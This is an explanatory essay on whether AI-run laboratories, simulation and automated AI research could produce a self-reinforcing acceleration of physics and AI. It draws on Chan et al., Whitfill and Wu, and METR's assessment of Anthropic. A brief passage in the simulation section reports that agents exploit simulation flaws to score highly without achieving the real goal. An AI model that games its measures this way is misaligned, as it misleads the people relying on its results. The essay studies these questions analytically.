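James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who has built virtual laboratories run by AI agents, told Hall that automation is still limited to a few kinds of experiment, "mostly some chemistry experiments", and that automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive. Experiments on animals are much harder to automate. So is much of experimental physics, because robots are best at repeating a procedure and physicists often have to get a new one to work for the first time. A student may spend months building an apparatus that nobody has built before.

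Google DeepMind expects the cost to be more than any one laboratory or institution can afford, and suggests that governments build shared facilities. The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a national network. Companies are also selling access. R&D World reports that in March 2026 Ginkgo launched a service in which a scientist describes an experiment in ordinary language and an AI agent immediately quotes a price for running it on Ginkgo's machines. This could help small laboratories a great deal, because they can pay for a single run without buying the robots.

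When laboratories are shared, someone has to decide who gets to use them. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose markets in which people and AI agents bid for laboratory time and data. The agents would have to judge whether an answer was likely to be worth its cost. A market could stop many agents from running the same experiment, but it would probably favour questions with a commercial payoff. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that economic value can't capture everything that matters about a result.

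Automated laboratories could still contribute indirectly to a singularity. With them, more money could buy more experiments without requiring more trained scientists, so a richer economy could keep adding laboratories. That would bring physics closer to the models in which economic growth pays for more research. It would ease the limits on instruments and money, but experiments would still take time, and some would still have to wait for the results of others.

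### Giving AI's advice to people

Laboratories could also run more experiments if a chatbot could talk people with little training through difficult procedures. They could then expand without waiting for robots or new PhDs.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a physical laboratory. They were split into two groups of about equal size. One could use language models from mid-2025, while the other had only the internet. In the group with the models, 5.2 percent (roughly four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent (roughly five people) in the other group.

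The models clearly didn't turn beginners into competent laboratory workers. But so few people in either group succeeded that the trial could have missed even a doubling of the success rate. Completing a whole sequence is also a demanding measure. If a procedure has five steps and a beginner has a 55 percent chance of getting each one right, she completes it 5 percent of the time. Raising her chance at each step to 65 percent, a considerable improvement, raises the total only to 12 percent.

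The beginners probably lacked experience more than written advice. A beginner can read in a model's answer that a solution should look slightly cloudy but, having never seen it, has to decide how cloudy that is. According to Infobae, Ross King, a computational biologist at the University of Cambridge, told Nature that AI-generated protocols tend to be more like recipes. Like an experienced cook with a recipe, an experienced physicist can probably do a lot with an AI's protocol, because she knows what normal looks like and can describe precisely what has gone wrong.

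The supply of skilled experimenters may therefore limit testing even where equipment is plentiful. The trial used biology tasks, and its models are now more than a year old. A model that monitored the bench through a camera and corrected mistakes as they happened might do much better, but nobody seems to have tested one in a trial of that size.

### Can simulation replace the experiment?

Computational fields avoid most of these problems. Codreanu told Gamble that they can run the whole cycle of proposing and testing ideas on computers, although they still need computing power and good data. Physicists can do the same wherever they know the governing law and can solve its equations.

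Simulation is most useful as a filter. Suppose AI proposes 1,000 new materials, of which 50 would work. If a simulation passes 90 percent of the good ones and rejects 90 percent of the bad ones, 45 good and 95 bad candidates go on to the laboratory. The laboratory runs 140 tests instead of 1,000 and still finds 45 of the 50 working materials. Its hit rate rises from 5 percent to 32 percent, which would speed up discovery more than adding five laboratories of the same size.

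However, the five good materials that the simulation rejected may be the most interesting. A simulation is built from known physics, so it will tend to reject a material that works for a reason nobody has thought of. Physicists who tested only the materials that passed the simulation would miss results that could correct it.

Some systems are also too hard to simulate exactly. In general, describing the quantum state of 50 interacting spins (tiny magnets that can point up or down) takes about a million billion numbers, and each additional spin doubles that. Physicists use approximations instead. These work very well for some materials but badly for others, including high-temperature superconductors, which are among the materials for which good predictions would be most valuable.

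AI agents may make the problem worse. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents are particularly good at finding simulation flaws that give a high score without achieving the real goal. An agent that tries a million designs is more likely to find such a flaw than a student who tries twenty. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that simulations should filter experiments rather than replace them, which seems right except where the theory has already passed very strict tests.

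### How much is left in the old data?

Physicists could also skip some new experiments by learning more from old ones. Archives hold decades of measurements, many of which nobody has studied closely. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the clearest AI breakthroughs so far tend to come in fields that already had good data.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, made the boldest version of this argument in his 2008 essay "That Alien Message". In the story, a civilisation much cleverer than ours receives a slow, coded message from outside its universe. Its people have a long time to think between parts of the message, and they work out a great deal about the senders' world from very little data. Yudkowsky argues that human scientists use evidence inefficiently, so their need for many experiments is weak evidence of what a much better mind would need. He claims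 that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

He is careful to say that it would not necessarily be the leading hypothesis, and that qualification matters. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two theories change with new data as follows:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the data under theory 1 / probability of the data under theory 2)

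If both theories predict the data equally well, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, however long anyone thinks. For an apple that falls one metre, the predictions of Newton's theory and general relativity differ by around a billionth of a metre. A pixel in a webcam picture might cover a millimetre, about a million times more, so three ordinary frames, or even three million, could hardly favour either theory. The superintelligence might prefer general relativity because it was more elegant, but Kepler's theory that the regular solids determine the spacing of the planets' orbits was also elegant, and it was wrong.

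Yudkowsky's argument can be stronger when the data are better. In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed. General relativity explained the discrepancy in 1915, so useful evidence for the theory had been in print for 56 years. A much more intelligent reader might have worked out the theory decades earlier without new observations.

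But Mercury's orbit alone didn't settle the matter. Le Verrier thought an unseen planet was pulling on Mercury, and astronomers spent years looking for it. To separate the theories more clearly, physicists needed to measure something that the two predicted differently. General relativity predicts that the Sun bends passing starlight by 1.75 seconds of arc, twice the amount calculated from Newton's theory, and astronomers had to wait for the eclipse of 1919 to check. Someone who had found general relativity in 1870 would have known exactly what to look for, which could have saved a lot of time, but would still have needed an eclipse and a telescope.

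Old data are also weak evidence about causes. Tomašev and colleagues point out that records of past conditions show correlations, which can't reliably predict what a system will do under new conditions without further assumptions. If every sample in an archive that carried a high current was also unusually pure, the archive can't show whether purity or some other feature of those samples caused the high current. A physicist would have to make a pure sample without the other feature and measure it.

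The data needed to test a new theory were often never recorded. Bunches of protons cross inside the LHC's main detectors up to 40 million times a second, and the experiments keep full records of at most a few thousand of those crossings per second. Physicists decided in advance what looked interesting enough to save. If a new theory predicts something in the discarded collisions, an AI cannot recover that data, however intelligent it is.

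Reanalysis could still produce a burst of discoveries, possibly a large one, because a capable AI could examine every archive in physics at once. Later progress would depend on how quickly new data arrived. The archives would be most useful for deciding which measurements to make next, and those measurements would have to wait for available cryostats.

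## Does faster science produce better AI?

Suppose better experiments and faster laboratories double the pace of discovery in physics. If nothing physicists learn improves their AI tools, the pace stays at that level and there is no singularity.

Progress in physics feeds back into AI through several steps, each of which can weaken the effect. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strength of a feedback loop is the product of the strengths of its links. As an invented example, suppose that 1 percent better AI produces 0.5 percent more progress in physics, 1 percent more progress in physics produces 0.2 percent better chips, and 1 percent better chips produce 0.5 percent better AI. The original 1 percent improvement in AI then leads to a further improvement of only 0.05 percent. Separate loops add together, though, so a weak loop through physics could still push the total past the threshold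 if another loop were already close to it.

### Three ways back to the AI

| Return path | What has to happen before the AI improves | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| New results as training data | Scientists release the results and developers train another model | Several months or more |
| Better chips and cheaper power | Engineers develop the discovery, then build factories, data centres or power plants | Years, sometimes decades |
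| Better algorithms | Researchers test the new software on existing chips and install it | Hours to months |

In the first and seemingly most direct path, physicists publish a result and the next model learns from it. But a training run can take three months or more, and a month of laboratory work may add only a few pages to training data that already covers much of the public internet.

New data could become more valuable as existing data runs short. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of AI progress after 2028, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, by Alan Chan of the research group GovAI and 21 co-authors, some of them at OpenAI and Anthropic. In mathematics and coding, developers have worked around this shortage by having models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. A computer can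 check those attempts in seconds, but a physicist has to make a proposed measurement to check it.

Training on experimental results would also mainly improve a model's knowledge of experiments. A model trained on data from thousands of failed samples might propose samples that succeed more often, but that wouldn't obviously help anyone design a better language model.

#### Chips and power

The case that physics has improved AI is stronger for chips, but advances have taken a long time to reach production. In 1986 the Japanese engineer Hiroo Kinoshita presented the first images made with what is now called extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints very fine patterns on silicon. Chip makers began large-scale production with it in about 2019. Some discoveries reach products sooner. Physicists discovered giant magnetoresistance, a large change in a material's electrical resistance in a magnetic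 field, in 1988, and IBM was selling disk drives based on it nine years later, by the end of 1997.

AI could shorten the development work, but Chan and colleagues note that hardware improvements usually depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years.

A single discovery would also improve AI less than one might expect. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that doubling the computing power used for training adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. The world's total AI computing power already doubles about every seven months, mostly because companies keep buying chips. A discovery that doubled the performance of every chip would therefore add about as much computing power as seven months of existing growth.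 To sustain an acceleration, physicists would have to keep making such discoveries at ever shorter intervals.

Cheaper power would help in a similar way, by letting companies run more chips. But factories have to make better solar cells before anyone can build a power plant with them, and power isn't the only obstacle to building data centres. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

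AI has already contributed to the design of a chip. In 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, a system in which Gemini models propose changes to computer code, software tests each change, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. AlphaEvolve proposed removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for Google's TPUs, the chips on which the company trains Gemini. Google's engineers checked the change and included it in the design of a forthcoming TPU.

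AlphaEvolve's smaller circuit is a case of AI improving the hardware that AI runs on, but it closes only part of the feedback loop. Google DeepMind acknowledged that other design software had found the same improvement at a later stage. The change required no new physics, because software could confirm that the smaller circuit gave the same answers as the old one. Google still had to manufacture the chip, and AlphaEvolve could not speed that up.

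#### Algorithms

AlphaEvolve's contribution to software had a quicker effect. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports that it cut the time needed to train a language model by 1 percent, which would shorten a 100-day training run by one day. The gain is small, but Google could use it on the chips it already had, and an improved model can start work on the next improvement almost immediately.

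Physicists also sometimes contribute to algorithms. In 2015, researchers used ideas from thermodynamics to create diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into images. Popular image generators used the method seven years later. But most research on algorithms doesn't need a physics laboratory, so the fast path to better AI, through algorithms, mostly bypasses the research loop. Economists also have the best figures for this path.

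### How fast could AI software improve itself?

If AI did all AI R&D on a fixed stock of chips, k would be about 1, so progress would accelerate if r, the returns to research effort, exceeded 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research.

To project the pace, they average the estimates for the three subfields, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01 in the growth equation. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1.40 − 1.01), or about 1.31, so each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. They take 4.5 months as the length of the first doubling, based on recent software progress. Nine doublings then take

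4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, progress that now takes a year would take about five weeks.

This projection starts only once AI has fully automated AI R&D. It also holds only if r stays at its estimated level and no other bottleneck appears. Chan and colleagues list several possible bottlenecks, including shortages of computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and training runs that take months.

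The result is also sensitive to r. If r were 1.2 and β stayed the same, reaching the tenfold pace would take just over two and a half years. The 90 percent intervals for the three subfields run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so only the third lies entirely above the threshold of 1.

A λ of 1.40 is also surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6, even though some of them would probably duplicate each other's work. The most likely explanation is that companies were buying many more chips in the same years, and those chips made possible some of the progress attributed to researchers. Chan and colleagues warn that this would make r look too high, but they also give reasons it might be too low. For example, most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training.

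The equation can't hold for long. After the first 17 months, any number of further doublings would fit into about another month and a half. Real companies would be limited by problems that have to be solved in sequence and by the speed of their chips.

These figures are for AI software, and no comparable estimate shows that experimental physics exceeds the threshold. The values that MacAskill and Moorhouse use for technology as a whole give an r of only about 0.31. In an experimental science, k would probably also be well below 1, because running twice as many AI physicists doesn't provide twice as many cryostats.

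### Would AI researchers run out of computing power?

Like physicists who queue for a cryostat, AI researchers have to wait for equipment. They usually have to train a model to test an idea, and training takes chips. If thinking can't make up for a shortage of chips, millions of AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well computing and researchers can substitute for each other. They collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If companies responded by buying far more computing per employee, the two are probably good substitutes. The measure is σ, the elasticity of substitution from the weak-link models. If σ is below 1, the supply of chips eventually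 limits progress.

They ran the analysis in two ways:

| What counts as the research input | Estimated σ | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| The total computing power used for research | 2.58 | Thinking can replace computing |
| The number of experiments close in size to the leading models | −0.10 | Thinking can't replace experiments |

This estimate of σ is negative, which the model does not allow, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

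The two versions give different results because the leading models grew so quickly. A single calculation became much cheaper, but an experiment close to the size of the latest model became more expensive, and its cost rose faster than wages. The second version is right if researchers have to test ideas at nearly full size, while the first is closer to the truth if they can learn what they need from small models.

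In the second version, better algorithms don't relieve the shortage. They make each experiment more efficient, but also the next leading model, so a company can still run only as many full-size experiments as before. AI software could then improve explosively only if ideas got easier to find as the software advanced. But in that case human researchers could cause explosive improvement without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

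The available data can't show which version is right. Companies don't publish how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of what they used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which 90 percent of R&D computing went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. An error of the same size every year would matter little, but the true ratio may have changed over time. The assumption is especially problematic for the second version because it holds constant the number of full-size experiments, whose effect the analysis is supposed to measure.

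A company could learn much more by giving randomly chosen teams extra staff or extra chips and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this but acknowledge that it would be expensive. As a cheaper alternative, they propose asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimate how strong the software loop is now. They calculate that AI progress would become self-sustaining if each point on the Epoch index raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. If all of that gain had come during the index's 16-point rise since early 2025, each point would have added about 9 percent, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about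 4.

In this calculation, r is 1 and k is about 0.56, so k·r is also about 0.56, well below the threshold of 1. It could be lower, because Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated their gains. But using the other estimate of r, 1.2 to 1.9, would put k·r between 0.68 and 1.07. The comparison is rough because the two estimates measure research effort somewhat differently, though it suggests that 0.56 is not safely below the threshold.

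An average over 16 points could also hide a recent change. If productivity had doubled over the last four points, from two to four times its original level, each of those points would have added 19 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is probably increasing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

#### What Anthropic has measured

In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI R&D work, up from about 1 percent in March (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). "Leads" means that Claude does the work by itself with only high-level human supervision. But the figure doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. If the tasks that Claude leads are the easy ones, or if everyone still has to wait for the same experiments, the company could automate a quarter of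 its work and progress only slightly faster.

Anthropic did not claim at that point that its rate of progress had doubled for any sustained period. Thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the technical report for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

An outside assessment soon gave a higher figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November, after its researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. As quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, it found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute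 had not caused this, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI. On that estimate, scores would have risen about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI.

In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated R&D did not adequately support its conclusion, and that the report's staff survey provided little evidence. METR remains wary of such surveys. Anthropic's employees said in October that the best internal model made them up to 12 times as productive, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence.

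The new result is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development, but the size of the effect is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The benchmarks also mostly contain tasks with clear answers, which may exaggerate the improvement in AI's general usefulness. Outsiders can't check much of the work, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions by saying the details could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

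#### A faster pace or a rising one?

Even if Anthropic is progressing exactly twice as fast, the loop need not be self-sustaining, because the company may have moved to a faster but steady pace. Epoch AI tested this with public data on four measures of AI's abilities. Progress on three of them had sped up, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. For those three, a pair of straight lines, representing a change from one steady pace to another, fit best and predicted new data better than a curve that accelerates towards infinity. But public data would not yet show a change in a company's unreleased models.

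AI may also be speeding up only the parts of the work that suit it. Cunningham and colleagues say this could cause a temporary growth spurt. If two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper, the total cost falls by slightly less than half. The spurt then ends unless AI can also improve the other process.

METR found no convincing evidence that a bottleneck would stop further progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own. People still direct the research, and AI mostly assists them.

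#### What happens when agents choose the experiments

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, suggest why people are still in charge. (Kapoor and Narayanan, who have warned that AI could slow science, are among the authors.) They took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work.

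The agents did all the engineering without help, but made little progress on the questions. The graders clearly rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions close to those the human researchers took, but abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours, often after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Each had used less than half its budget by the end. The agents also asked other AI systems to review their drafts, which found many of the faults the graders later complained about, but the agents mostly added caveats and carried on.

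The test covered two papers, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. They might also have preferred their own approach to the problem. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way. But stronger models have since come out, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with some of them.

The agents showed the same weaknesses as in the physics experiments. They could carry out a plan very well, but they chose poor tests and didn't recognise when to start again. AI research is one of the easiest sciences to automate, since an agent can run its own experiments on a computer. If agents lack the judgement to do this well, they would have the same problem in a physics laboratory, where experiments take longer and cost more.

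### From better AI to better physics

AI research and physics could still end up speeding each other up. AI companies might first automate their own research and produce AI far more capable than today's, which physicists could then use to design experiments and develop theories. Most of the improvement in these tools would have come from automated AI research, without waiting for any discovery in physics. If the tools then led to much better chips, advances in physics would improve AI as well.

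This route depends on whether progress in AI research carries over to other fields. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful elsewhere. The narrow abilities could accelerate without the broad ones, because software can quickly check whether an algorithm has improved. Mathematics and computational chemistry might then advance very fast while messier subjects moved slowly.

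Chan and colleagues take an intelligence explosion seriously, but caution that even generally superhuman AI might not greatly accelerate technology. Scientists would need time to run experiments, companies would have to create supply chains for specialised materials, and both would have to follow regulations.

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) doubts that automated AI research would rapidly produce such an AI. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed argues that AI gets good at what it can practise, and that AI companies don't have the data it would need to practise most things. Programmers leave behind the code itself, but in most fields people leave only descriptions of what they did. He compares training a model on those descriptions to teaching a chess program with commentary instead of games.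 A model that learned more from each example would still need examples of the right kind.

He argues that simulation wouldn't fill the gap either, because an AI can't tell whether it is improving at a task that it doesn't yet understand. It would get better at its own tests and discover only once it was deployed that they differ from the task. He expects AI to acquire most abilities through slow and expensive use in the real world.

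Reed admits that his claims are bombastic and that part of his argument is a guess. His case is stronger for business than for physics. It relies partly on the idea that nobody can simulate what customers will want before they choose, whereas physicists can simulate a good deal of nature from known laws. But his point about practice applies well to laboratory work, since published papers usually leave out problems such as loose cables and ruined samples.

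The most serious objection is that an AI might learn to learn from very little data, as a person does when learning to use the equipment in a new laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues think it possible that AI working only on benchmarks could discover a way for models to do this while people were using them, which would quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress. Reed replies that researchers could not develop such a method without testing it on a wide range of real problems. Neither side has direct evidence.

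If Reed is right, a company that wanted its AI to run a cryostat well would have to let it run one many times and record the results, including failures. The research loop could supply that practice, and automated laboratories could supply more. But the AI would gain experience only as fast as the samples cooled, so abilities that took a few weeks to develop in a data centre could take years to reach the laboratory.
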